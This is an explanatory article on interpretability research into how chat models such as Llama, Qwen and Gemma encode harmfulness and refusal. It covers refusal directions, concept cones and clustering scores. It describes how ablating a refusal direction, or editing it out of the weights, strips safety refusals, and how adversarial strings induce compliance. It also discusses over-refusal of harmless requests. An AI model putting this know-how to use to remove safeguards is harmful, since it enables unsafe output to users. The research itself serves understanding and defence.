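# Recognizing a request and deciding whether to refuse it: two separate signals inside language models

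## What does it mean for a model to recognize a request, and how are its internal states read?

A chat model is a language model that its developers have trained further to answer users. Part of that training is meant to teach the model to carry out ordinary requests and refuse those that could cause harm. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside such models, examine what happens between the request and the refusal. At that stage, the model's internal state may carry at least two pieces of information, namely what kind of request it received and whether it is going to refuse. These are hard to tell apart because they usually go together.

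A model's replies alone cannot separate recognizing a harmful request from refusing it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that two models with identical inputs and outputs may run radically different computations. A single reply can also have more than one explanation. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Llama 3, an open-weight chat model from Meta. A user asks for the easiest way to sever their employment with a company, and the model declines and suggests a career counselor. The model may have classed the question as dangerous, or the word "sever" may have triggered a refusal although nothing in the model marked the request as harmful. A harmful answer is just as ambiguous, since the model may have missed the harm, or recognized it and answered anyway.

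### Four cases, two of them informative

A request is harmful or harmless, and the model refuses or complies, so there are four cases. The model behaves correctly when it refuses a harmful request or answers a harmless one. It makes a mistake when it complies with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. Refusing a harmless request is called over-refusal, and it often happens because the request contains an alarming word.

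To tell whether an internal quantity tracks harm or the decision to refuse, we need prompts that the model handles wrongly. On prompts it handles correctly, both kinds of quantity would be high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones. But if the model accepts a harmful request, a quantity that tracks harm should be high, while one that tracks refusal should be low. The reverse should hold when the model refuses a harmless request.

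Such prompts are scarce. Zhao and colleagues found that their three models refused almost everything in AdvBench and JailbreakBench, two standard collections of plainly harmful requests, so they added SORRY-Bench, which has 44 categories of unsafe request, including some that models often fail to refuse. To find harmless prompts that the models refused, they searched XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that use words such as "kill" and "strangle". The prompts the models mishandled therefore come partly from different datasets than those they handled correctly, and differences in topic or phrasing between datasets could explain some of what a comparison of the two groups shows.

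Sorting prompts into the four cases also requires a rule for what counts as a refusal. Usually, a reply counts as one if it contains a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) adds a second score from Llama Guard 2, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, because the phrase rule can misclassify replies. One reply in the paper's experiments opened with a refusal and then supplied the harmful content anyway. Another reply, to a request for proof that the Earth is flat, explained that the Earth is round, which was harmless but included no refusal phrase.

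### Where in the prompt to look

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long vector of numbers for each token position. This vector is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it. With $\mathbf{x}_i^{(l)}$ for the vector at position $i$ on entry to layer $l$, one layer does this:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i^{(l)} = \mathbf{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(\mathbf{x}_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad \mathbf{x}_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i^{(l)}).$$

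An activation is the value of such a vector for a given input, layer and position. The MLP, a small feed-forward network, processes each position separately. Attention moves information between positions. For position $i$, it computes a weight for every position from the first up to $i$ and adds a weighted sum of vectors derived from those positions. The subscript $1{:}i$ marks this range, which means that a position can hold information about everything before it but nothing about what follows.

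Before a request reaches the model, software wraps it in a chat template, a fixed set of special tokens that mark who is speaking. In Llama 2, a short closing tag follows the user's text. In Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen models, a marker ends the user's turn and more tokens open the assistant's turn. The final token of the user's text is called the last instruction token, and all the template tokens between it and the reply are called the post-instruction tokens.

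Both places have access to the whole request through attention. The post-instruction tokens are also the same for every request, so any difference in their activations between two prompts came in through attention to the earlier text. Arditi and colleagues searched the whole post-instruction region for the direction that best controls refusal, and in nine of their 13 models it came from the last position. Zhao and colleagues compared that position with the last instruction token. Later work such as *HARC* (2026) keeps the same pair and adds positions inside the reply.

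*Before the Choice* (2026) points out that the complete input to a deterministic model constrains the activations that follow, so the interesting question is how the model comes to represent and organize information it already had. A human reader can tell from the text of a request that it is harmful, so the presence of that information in the prompt is not enough to show that a model recognizes it. Recognition has to mean that the model's computation has turned the text into a state that marks the request as harmful and that later steps can use.

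### Reading a direction and changing it

The simplest way to look for such a state is to compare averages. Take a set $A$ of prompts with some property and a set $B$ without it, fix a layer and a position, and subtract the means:

$$\mathbf{r} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A}\mathbf{x}(a) - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B}\mathbf{x}(b), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{r}} = \frac{\mathbf{r}}{\lVert\mathbf{r}\rVert}.$$

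This is the difference-in-means direction, and $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ is the same direction scaled to length one. Arditi and colleagues computed theirs from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, very little data by the field's standards.

A direction yields a score for any new prompt. The projection $\hat{\mathbf{r}}^\top\mathbf{x}$ measures how far the activation extends along the direction. Cosine similarity divides out the length of the activation as well and leaves a number between −1 and 1:

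$$\cos(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{r}) = \frac{\mathbf{x}^\top\mathbf{r}}{\lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{r}\rVert}.$$

Zhao and colleagues use cosine similarity to test whether a prompt is closer to refused harmful requests or to accepted harmless ones. They subtract its similarity to the mean of the harmless group from its similarity to the mean of the harmful group, so a positive result means the prompt is closer to the harmful group. They set the cutoff at zero for simplicity but acknowledge that the right value may be different, since the groups probably overlap.

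A probe learns its direction instead of computing it from averages. In the common linear form it outputs a probability

$$p = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{x} + b),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training adjusts $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ until $p$ predicts the property. As *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) stresses, researchers train the probe afterwards, on a frozen model. It is their instrument and plays no part in the model's own operation.

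Two further operations change the activations during a run. Steering adds a direction:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \alpha\mathbf{r},$$

with $\alpha$ setting the strength (both of the studies above simply use 1). Directional ablation deletes whatever component the activation has along the direction:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\hat{\mathbf{r}}^\top\mathbf{x}.$$

Arditi and colleagues steer at a single layer, across all token positions. They ablate at every layer and token position, so that no later layer can restore the component.

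### Decodable and used

A successful probe shows that a property is decodable, meaning that an observer can recover it from the activations. Information counts as used if changing it changes what the model does, which probing alone cannot establish.

The information that can be decoded from a system's internal states can differ from the information the system uses, and not only in language models. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from neuroscience in which researchers can decode the category of a seen object from broad parts of the human visual system, but only some of those representations predict how people categorize it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports mismatches in both directions in vision models that count objects. The experiments used patching, which replaces a token's activations with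 ones from another run. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the tokens that cover the objects, but patching those tokens no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, patching flipped the answer even though probes recovered little about the count.

Probe accuracy can also mislead because a flexible probe may memorize its training labels. Researchers check for this with control tasks, whose labels are arbitrary. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) cites a 2020 result by Voita and Titov in which accuracy at one layer was 97.5 percent on the real task and 91.9 percent on the control task. The tasks differed much more in how many bits it took to transmit the labels with the representation's help, with 85 kilobits for the real labels and 470 for the arbitrary ones.

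The direct way to test whether a model uses a piece of information is to remove it and see how the behavior changes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) credits Elazar and colleagues with making this test explicit in 2021 as amnesic probing. They found that how accurately a probe reads a property need not correlate with how important that property is for the task. Directional ablation applies the same idea to one direction. Information that can be decoded is sometimes also used. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* describes a model that predicts legal moves in a board game. Probes recovered the state of the board from the model's internal state, and intervening on that state shifted the predicted moves to match the altered board.

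A model's compliance with a harmful request is poor evidence that it failed to recognize the harm. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) divided the activations of instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models into regions and found some that contained only harmful prompts. Gemma refused every prompt in 23 of its 37 such regions, and Llama did so in 52 of 91. In each of the remaining regions, the model complied with at least one prompt, even though its activations still distinguished that prompt from benign ones.

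An intervention can show that a component affects a model's behavior without showing what the component does. Hu and colleagues call the first causal relevance and the second causal role. When Arditi and colleagues steered the model Gemma 7B along its refusal direction, it refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. The direction is therefore causally relevant, but its role is unclear. It might represent a decision to refuse, with the talk of danger as a stock excuse, or it might represent danger, with refusal as the consequence. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that "refusal direction" is a functional label and that the direction could represent "harm" or "danger".

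### A worked example in two dimensions

A two-coordinate example shows how one direction can combine harm and refusal. Suppose the first coordinate of a residual stream represents harm and the second represents refusal. Refused harmful requests average (4, 3), and accepted harmless ones average (0, 0). The difference in means is (4, 3), which has length 5, so the unit direction is (0.8, 0.6). The two averages project onto this direction at 5 and 0, so the natural threshold for predicting a refusal is the midpoint, 2.5.

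| Request | (harm, refusal) | Projection | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, refused | (4, 3) | 5.0 | refusal | refusal |
| Harmless, accepted | (0, 0) | 0.0 | compliance | compliance |
| Harmful, accepted | (4, 0) | 3.2 | refusal | compliance |
| Harmless, refused | (0, 3) | 1.8 | compliance | refusal |

The direction correctly classifies the prompts that produced it, but it gives the wrong decision both when the model accepts a harmful request and when it refuses a harmless one. It would classify harm correctly in all four cases, but only because harm happens to separate the two original groups by more than refusal does. If the 3 and the 4 were swapped, it would classify refusal correctly in all four cases but get harm wrong in both mismatched ones. A contrast between refused harmful and accepted harmless requests therefore mixes harm and refusal, in proportion to how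 much each happens to differ between the groups at that layer and position.

Because the direction mixes harm and refusal, interventions that use it change both. Steering a harmless request by (4, 3) raises its harm and refusal coordinates together. Ablating the direction moves a refused harmful request from (4, 3) to (0, 0), so if the model then complies, the loss of either coordinate could be the reason. Holding one property fixed isolates the other. Subtracting accepted harmful from refused harmful requests gives (0, 3), which is only refusal, and subtracting refused harmless from refused harmful requests gives (4, 0), which is only harm. Both subtractions need mismatched prompts (accepted harmful or refused harmless), which are scarce.

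Real models have thousands of coordinates and no labeled axes, and Barez and colleagues caution that a direction that controls refusal may not be the only representation of it, or a complete one. The mixing in the toy case also occurs in experiments on real models. Arditi and colleagues filtered their validation and test prompts to keep harmful ones the model was likely to refuse and harmless ones it was unlikely to refuse. This filtering makes sense for measuring whether an intervention switches refusal on or off, but it removes the prompts needed to distinguish harmfulness from refusal. The same contrast between harmful and harmless prompts defines the refusal direction in *Risk and Refusal* (2026), which studies how models respond to suicidal ideation, and in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026), which uses 450 prompts of each kind.

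Most of these experiments also take harmfulness as the thing the model recognizes. Harmfulness is convenient to study because labeled collections of harmful requests exist and safety training leads models to treat those requests differently. But it is narrower than recognizing a command, for which a model would have to represent that a piece of text is a request and what is being requested, whether or not the request is dangerous. The usual contrast between harmful and harmless prompts is poorly suited to finding this representation. The harmless prompts come mostly from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions such as rewriting a sentence in the negative, so both sides of the subtraction consist of commands, and whatever all commands have in common cancels out.

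## What did the discovery of a single refusal direction show?

Arditi and colleagues compared harmful and harmless prompts, a contrast that later studies adopted, and found a single refusal direction in each of 13 open-weight chat models. When they removed it, the model stopped refusing harmful requests, and when they added it, the model refused harmless ones. The models came from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3) and had 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. For safety training, Gemma and the Llama models had gone through preference optimization, which trains a model on comparisons between replies, while Qwen and Yi had gone through fine-tuning. The result is therefore unlikely to depend on one training method.

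### Finding the direction

The harmful prompts came from AdvBench and similar collections. Arditi and colleagues computed candidate directions from 128 prompts per class and used another 32 per class to choose among those directions. They kept both sets separate from the prompts in their final tests.

They computed a difference in means at every layer and every post-instruction position. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and five post-instruction tokens, which makes 160 candidates. The next step was to pick one by its causal effect. Generating full replies for every candidate would have been slow, so they looked only at how a reply would begin. Each model opens its refusals with a few characteristic tokens, such as the "I" of "I cannot". If $P$ is the total probability of those tokens, the score is its log-odds:

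$$m = \log\frac{P}{1-P}.$$

A score above zero means that a refusal is more likely than not. Arditi and colleagues chose the candidate whose ablation lowered this score most on harmful prompts, provided that, on harmless prompts, adding it raised the average score above zero and ablating it barely changed the model's predictions. They also excluded the last fifth of the layers, because a direction so close to the output might encode only the word "I". Ablating it would then prevent the model from saying that word without revealing anything about refusal.

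Since every candidate contrasts harmful with harmless prompts, the winner is the harm contrast that happens to control refusal best.

The location of the selected refusal direction varied by model. In Llama 2 70B, it came from about a quarter of the way through the layers, and in Qwen 72B, from more than three-quarters of the way through. In both Llama 3 models, it came from the marker that ends the user's turn, which is the first token after the request.

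### Necessary and sufficient

Arditi and colleagues tested ablation mainly on the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, which cover ten categories from harassment to fraud. The models normally refused nearly all of these requests, but ablating the direction made them refuse less often and give unsafe replies. In Llama 3 8B, the refusal rate fell from 95 percent to 1 percent, and the share of replies that Llama Guard 2 rated safe fell from 97 percent to 15 percent. They also tested adding the direction, using 100 harmless instructions from Alpaca. The models normally carried out these instructions but refused them when the direction was added.

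Arditi and colleagues conclude that the direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal. They call it necessary because the models mostly fail to refuse without it, and sufficient because adding it makes them refuse requests they would otherwise answer. Other directions could also be necessary or sufficient in these senses.

The two terms also fit some models better than others. On the harmless validation prompts, adding the direction gave Llama 3 8B average log-odds of refusal of 7.7, which corresponds to a probability above 99 percent. In Llama 3 70B the average was only 0.126, or about 53 percent, so the direction barely passed the test for being sufficient.

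Llama 2 does not always need its refusal direction to avoid giving harmful answers. Its default system prompt is a standing instruction, placed before the conversation, to avoid harmful content. On 159 requests from another benchmark, HarmBench, Llama 2 7B with the direction removed gave harmful answers 79.9 percent of the time without a system prompt, but only 22.6 percent with the default one. For the 70B model, the figures were 62.9 and 4.4 percent. The Qwen models showed no comparable drop, even with Llama 2's system prompt. In Llama 2, then, a written instruction can block most harmful answers through a mechanism that still works after this direction is removed.

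### What else changed

Arditi and colleagues also made the ablation permanent by editing the models' weights, then ran standard benchmarks on the edited models to see what else the direction affected. Scores on tests of general knowledge, science questions, common sense and school mathematics fell by less than one percentage point on average, and most of the changes were within the noise. Qwen 7B was the clearest exception, losing 6.3 points on the mathematics test GSM8K. Removing a direction that the models needed for general reasoning would have lowered scores far more.

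Removing the direction did, however, lower scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Scores fell in all 13 models, by 1.0 to 5.9 points and by about 3 on average. Arditi and colleagues suggest that the questions resemble ones that models refuse, since they touch on misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies. For example, when asked why the government lies about the truth that UFOs are alien ships, Llama 3 8B normally disputes the premise. Without the direction, it accepted the premise and listed reasons for a cover-up. Neither reply is a refusal, so in this case the direction influenced whether the model challenged a false claim.

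### Harm, danger or refusal

These results left open whether the direction represents refusal. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it might instead represent harm or danger. Another of their experiments bears on the question but doesn't settle it. Certain strings of apparently meaningless text can make a model comply with a harmful request when added after it. The researchers tested one such string in Qwen 1.8B on 128 harmful requests. Without the string, the activations lay strongly along the refusal direction, and they still did when a random string of the same length was added. With the effective string, the activations looked much like those for harmless requests, even though the harmful request was still in the prompt.

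This does not establish that the direction tracks refusal rather than harm, because the attention heads that contributed most to the direction had also shifted their attention from the request to the string. The model may have represented the harm elsewhere without this leading to a refusal, or information about the harm may never have reached the position where the direction was measured.

Arditi and colleagues contrast their result with that of Zou and colleagues, who found in 2023 that such strings left their representation of harmfulness largely unchanged. If both results are right, Zou's group was measuring something closer to harm, and Arditi's group something closer to refusal. But the evidence is thin, because the newer result comes from one string in one small model, and the groups extracted their directions differently.

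### A cone of directions

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) challenged the word "single" in the earlier paper's title. They started from a random vector, rather than averaging activations, and adjusted it by gradient descent, the method also used to train neural networks, until it met two requirements. Adding more of it had to make refusal steadily more likely, and ablating it had to make the model answer harmful requests without changing its behavior on harmless ones.

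In Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, this search produced directions that controlled refusal about as well as the difference-in-means direction, or better, with fewer side effects. Ablating the difference-in-means direction lowered Qwen 2.5 14B's TruthfulQA score from 70.8 to 63.3, while ablating the optimized direction lowered it to 67.9. Across seven models, the loss was 40 percent smaller on average with the optimized direction. Much of the loss therefore came from other things mixed into the difference-in-means direction along with refusal, though some loss remained in every model.

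Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for whole regions of such directions. They optimized a set of $N$ basis vectors at right angles to one another, so that every combination with non-negative weights would also control refusal:

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i\mathbf{b}_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\Big\}\setminus\{\mathbf{0}\}.$$

They call this region a concept cone. The definition excludes negative weights because they would allow one basis vector to work against another. A cone with two or more dimensions contains infinitely many directions.

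They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. They checked each cone by sampling 256 directions from it, and the weakest directions did much worse in cones with more dimensions. In Gemma 2 2B, performance dropped sharply beyond four dimensions. Larger Qwen models supported higher-dimensional cones than smaller ones, possibly because their longer activation vectors leave more room for distinct directions.

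Two directions at right angles do not necessarily belong to separate mechanisms. Ablating one leaves the component along the other unchanged at that point, but later layers process the altered activation nonlinearly and can mix the two. For example, Wollschläger and colleagues trained a refusal direction at a right angle to the difference in means and found that ablating either one weakened the other in later layers.

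They therefore proposed a stricter test, representational independence. Two directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ pass if ablating either one leaves the activation's cosine similarity to the other unchanged at every layer examined:

$$\cos(\mathbf{x}^{(l)},\lambda)=\cos(\mathbf{x}^{(l)}_{\mathrm{abl}(\mu)},\lambda), \qquad \cos(\mathbf{x}^{(l)},\mu)=\cos(\mathbf{x}^{(l)}_{\mathrm{abl}(\lambda)},\mu).$$

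Several directions came close to meeting this condition and still controlled refusal better than random vectors. Each new direction was weaker than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating several together suppressed refusal more than ablating one. Combining difference-in-means directions from different layers did not have this effect, which suggests that those directions were copies of one signal, unlike the independent ones.

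One objection is that an optimizer may find directions that can control a model but that the model never uses. Wollschläger and colleagues addressed this by searching for input text that would weaken one of the independent directions. They found some, so ordinary tokens can at least affect that direction. A second objection, which is harder to answer, is that the search trained every direction toward the same target replies, which the researchers had generated by intervening on the original difference-in-means direction. They acknowledge that shared targets may limit how distinct the resulting mechanisms are.

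### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests that are not dangerous. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, computed a separate refusal direction for each of 11 categories of request. Six concern safety or content policy, including hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Four cover requests that are incomplete, unanswerable, beyond the model's abilities or addressed to it as if it were human. The eleventh comes from XSTest, a collection of prompts built to provoke over-refusal.

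In Gemma 2 9B the directions differed clearly between categories. Typical cosine similarities were 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to perpendicular. Sampling noise cannot explain this, because directions computed from different prompts of the same category had similarities of about 0.95 or higher. The safety and policy directions grouped together, separately from the directions for requests the model could not answer.

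Steering produced much more uniform results. Joad and colleagues tested each direction on 200 prompts in Gemma, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Half the prompts were harmful and half were benign, and the models normally refused half of each kind. At the highest strength used for Gemma, every direction made the model refuse more than 90 percent of each kind. Joad and colleagues compare this shared effect to a single control knob.

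The comparison holds best at maximum strength. In Gemma, the direction for incomplete requests made the model refuse 47 percent of benign prompts at a strength where three safety and policy directions had already reached 100 percent. In Qwen, the same direction hardly changed the refusal rate. The directions lead to the same outcome in most cases, but some have a much stronger effect than others.

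The directions differed more in how the model worded its refusals. Joad and colleagues steered a model along several directions while asking it how to steal money from an old lady. The direction for incomplete requests made it reply that it could not understand the question, while the direction for requests that treat the model as human made it explain that it was an AI and had no feelings. In a larger sample from Gemma, every refusal produced by that second direction cited the model's limitations, while most directions from the safety categories produced refusals that mentioned harm or illegality.

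Ablation separated the categories more sharply than steering did. After Joad and colleagues ablated a safety-derived direction, refusals of unsafe requests collapsed, but the models still refused roughly 30 to 50 percent of the incomplete, unanswerable, unsupported and humanizing requests. They also tested each direction on a pool of prompts from all the categories. In Gemma, no single-category direction undid more than 14.1 percent of the refusals, while a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories undid 81.1 percent. The direction from their general safety category undid only 1.8 percent, which is hard to reconcile with the reported collapse of safety refusals, since most of the pool came from the safety and policy categories. The mixture's success still suggests that the categories share a component, though the size of that component is uncertain.

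Joad and colleagues looked for that component with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. For each category, they ranked the features by how much more often they were active on refused harmful prompts than on answered benign ones. Depending on the layer, 878 to 893 of the top 1,000 features appeared on all 11 lists. The rest belonged to particular categories and often matched a style of refusal or a topic. But ten of the 11 categories shared one pool of benign prompts, which probably makes the lists more alike.

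### How many directions can share one control

These findings are compatible if refusal depends on the sum of contributions from several directions. Suppose a model has two coordinates and refuses whenever their sum exceeds 5. A harmful request is at (4, 4), with a sum of 8, and a harmless one is at (0, 0). Ablating the first coordinate moves the harmful request to (0, 4), so the model answers it. The model also answers if the second coordinate is ablated instead, even though the two directions are perpendicular.

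Every direction between them works too. For a unit direction $(c, s)$ with $c$ and $s$ non-negative, ablation leaves a sum of

$$8 - 4(c+s)^2,$$

which lies between 0 and 4, since $(c+s)^2$ lies between 1 and 2. Adding six units of the same direction to the harmless request gives a sum of $6(c+s)$, which is at least 6, so the model refuses. The whole quarter-plane is therefore a two-dimensional cone in which each direction is both necessary and sufficient in the sense of Arditi and colleagues. Moving along $(1,-1)$, by contrast, changes nothing, because one coordinate loses what the other gains.

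Now suppose the model declines another request for a different reason, and that request sits at (0, 8). Ablating the first coordinate doesn't change it, so the model still refuses. Ablating the diagonal $(1,1)$ brings the sum to 0 for both kinds of refused request. This matches what Joad and colleagues saw, where single-category directions had narrow effects and the mixture had a broad one. If later layers also use the two coordinates separately to determine the wording, steering along one or the other would produce different excuses for the same refusal. Real models are not this simple, but the example shows that we can't tell how many separate decisions there are by counting the directions that can control refusal.

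Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, changed the reason a model gave for refusing, usually without stopping the refusal. They added the harmful-minus-harmless direction while Gemma 2 9B answered ten prompts about itself, such as requests for its system prompt, which it normally declined by describing itself as a language model. The model still declined in more than 80 percent of cases, but words about harm and safety rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. With random directions of equal size, the rate was about 1 to 2. The reverse experiment, which added a direction from the prompts about the model itself, had a much weaker effect on refusals of harmful requests. Khindkar and Povarova see the standard refusal direction as a mixture of components tied to different categories. The study is small, with ten prompts per test and one model family, but it shows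 that the direction carries content beyond the decision to decline.

*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to state the dispute precisely. It defines steering dimensionality as the smallest number of dimensions needed to induce and suppress a behavior reliably, with little gain from adding more. Steering dimensionality counts how many directions an intervention needs, whereas a concept cone describes how many would work. In the two-coordinate example, the cone has two dimensions, but controlling the request at (4, 4) takes only one.

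By this measure, safety refusals in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B were one-dimensional, even though different extraction methods gave distinct directions that worked about equally well. But when a prompt told the model to decline everything, including a question about nuclear fission and fusion, even five dimensions failed to control its refusals reliably. That fits the behavior of Llama 2, whose system prompt kept much of its effect without the refusal direction. The comparison between the two kinds of refusal is imperfect, though, because Wang and colleagues took the safety directions from prompts and the directions for instructed refusal from the end of completed replies, after the model had already refused or answered.

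One direction may not be enough in every model, either. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) reports that ablating a single direction suppressed refusal in small Qwen3 models but not in those with 8 billion parameters or more. Size alone cannot explain the difference, since Arditi and colleagues suppressed refusal by ablating one direction in an older Qwen model with 72 billion parameters.

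### Refusals of harmless requests

Refusals of harmless requests give a more direct check on what the standard direction contains. Joad and colleagues compared two difference-of-means directions in Gemma. The standard one subtracts the mean for answered harmless prompts from the mean for refused harmful ones. The other subtracts the same mean from the mean for refused harmless prompts, which holds harm fixed and should leave only refusal. In the earlier example with separate axes for harm and refusal, the cosine similarity between the two directions would be 0.6. They measured about 0.10 on their large training pool and 0.39 when they took the standard direction from XSTest.

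Subtracting accepted harmful prompts from refused harmful ones also holds harm fixed, and it gave a direction much closer to the standard one, with similarities of 0.47 to 0.68. But the two directions meant to isolate refusal were only weakly similar to each other, at 0.24 to 0.28. Either Gemma refuses harmless requests through a partly different mechanism, or the groups of prompts differ in something besides refusal, such as topic or wording. Refused harmless prompts also gave less stable estimates. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that activations for refused harmless requests vary along more dimensions than those for refused harmful ones, so an average over a few dozen of them may capture little of what they have in common.

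## What is the evidence that harmfulness and refusal are encoded separately?

If a model encodes harmfulness separately from refusal, the two signals should differ on requests that it mishandles, and an intervention might change one without changing the other. Two studies from 2023 and 2024 reported signs of this separation, and Zhao and colleagues then looked for it in several experiments.

### Early signs

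Adversarial prompts can make a chat model comply with a harmful request that it would otherwise refuse. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) tested whether such prompts work by making the model represent the request as harmless. They paired 64 harmful instructions from AdvBench with 64 benign ones from another dataset and found the main direction along which the activations of Vicuna-13B, an open-weight chat model, differed between the two instructions in each pair. This direction classified new instructions as harmful or harmless with over 90 percent accuracy. Accuracy stayed above 90 percent when they added either of two adversarial strings to the instructions, although the model complied about half the time with one string and nearly always with the other. Too few requests were misclassified to explain this much compliance, so the researchers concluded that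 other factors must account for it.

They also intervened on the activations. Under the stronger attack, Vicuna refused only 16 percent of harmful instructions. When they amplified each instruction's existing harmfulness reading, the model refused 83 percent of harmful instructions and still followed 92 percent of benign ones, down from 98 percent. The harmfulness reading could therefore influence refusal. But without a separate measure of refusal, they could not tell what the attack itself had changed.

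*On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (Zheng, Yin and colleagues, 2024) studied safety prompts, such as Llama 2's default system prompt. Models refuse more requests when given such a prompt. This might be because the prompt helps them recognize harmful requests, or because they already recognize them and the prompt only makes them more likely to refuse.

To compare these explanations, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write pairs of harmful and harmless "how to" questions that share a verb, such as how to construct a false narrative and how to construct a sturdy bridge. They kept 100 questions of each kind, with nearly the same average length, so that neither wording nor length would reveal which were harmful. They then gave the questions to eight chat models with about 7 billion parameters each and plotted the activations at the last input token.

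Internal representations of harmful and harmless questions were already well separated without a safety prompt, and adding one did not noticeably improve the separation. It moved the representations of both kinds of question in a direction in which refusals became more frequent. Llama 2 refused 4 percent of the harmless questions without a safety prompt and 21 percent with its default safety prompt.

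Zheng and colleagues found further evidence by turning the written safety prompt into a set of adjustable vectors and optimizing them. With the original default prompt, the eight models complied with an average of 10.3 percent of AdvBench requests. Training the vectors to sharpen the distinction between harmful and harmless questions left this almost unchanged, at 10.0 percent. Training them to move harmful questions toward refusal and harmless ones away from it reduced compliance to 0.5 percent. The comparison slightly favors the refusal objective, because the models could already tell the two kinds of question apart, which left the recognition objective little to improve.

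These results separate recognizing harm from refusing, but they give little evidence about where in the model each happens. Zheng and colleagues measured both signals at the same token and in the top layer, whose output the model converts directly into its next word. A refusal direction from that layer may partly encode the opening word of a refusal, which is why Arditi and colleagues left the last layers out of their search.

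### Deleting the end of the template

Zhao and colleagues studied Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. They first found that deleting the chat template's post-instruction tokens, so that the reply began directly after the user's text, made the models refuse fewer harmful requests from AdvBench.

| Model | Refusal rate with the full template | Refusal rate without post-instruction tokens |
|---|---|---|
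| Llama 2 7B | 100.0% | 85.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.0% | 58.9% |
| Qwen2 7B | 98.0% | 81.3% |

The models had access to the whole request at the last instruction token. Zhao and colleagues suspected that the models encode the request's harmfulness by that point and form the signal to refuse afterwards, at the post-instruction tokens.

Deleting the post-instruction tokens provides only weak support for this idea, because it also removes the markers that end the user's turn and begin the assistant's. The model may then continue the unfamiliar format as if it were a document instead of answering it. Most refusals also persisted after the deletion, even in Llama 3. The post-instruction tokens strengthen refusal in all three models, but the models can refuse without them.

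### Which group do mishandled requests resemble?

The next experiment used the two kinds of request that a model handles wrongly, harmful ones it accepts and harmless ones it refuses. At each layer, and separately for the last instruction token and the last post-instruction token, Zhao and colleagues averaged the activations of refused harmful requests and of accepted harmless ones. With $\boldsymbol\mu_{\mathrm{RH}}$ and $\boldsymbol\mu_{\mathrm{AH}}$ for these two averages, the clustering score of a prompt with activation $\mathbf{x}$ is

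$$s(\mathbf{x}) = \cos(\mathbf{x},\boldsymbol\mu_{\mathrm{RH}}) - \cos(\mathbf{x},\boldsymbol\mu_{\mathrm{AH}}).$$

As before, a positive score means that the prompt is closer to the refused harmful group. An equivalent form is

$$s(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{\mathbf{x}^\top}{\lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert}\left(\frac{\boldsymbol\mu_{\mathrm{RH}}}{\lVert\boldsymbol\mu_{\mathrm{RH}}\rVert} - \frac{\boldsymbol\mu_{\mathrm{AH}}}{\lVert\boldsymbol\mu_{\mathrm{AH}}\rVert}\right),$$

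which shows that it measures how far the activation, scaled to length one, extends along a single direction. That direction is a close relative of the difference in means. Although the paper speaks of clusters, the test comes down to a position on one line, with zero as the dividing point.

At the last instruction token, the mishandled requests were on average closer to others of the same harmfulness. Accepted harmful requests were closer to the refused harmful group, and refused harmless requests were closer to the accepted harmless group, in all three models and across the layers. At the last post-instruction token, the pattern reversed, and the mishandled requests were closer to others that had received the same response. The reversal appeared in early layers in Llama 3 and Qwen2 but only in later layers in Llama 2. Zhao and colleagues suspect that Llama 2 needs more layers to reach a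 decision because it is less capable.

They also checked the two tokens before the last instruction token and every template token after it. For each token, they averaged the score over the middle layers. Both kinds of mishandled request clustered by harmfulness in all three models only at the last instruction token.

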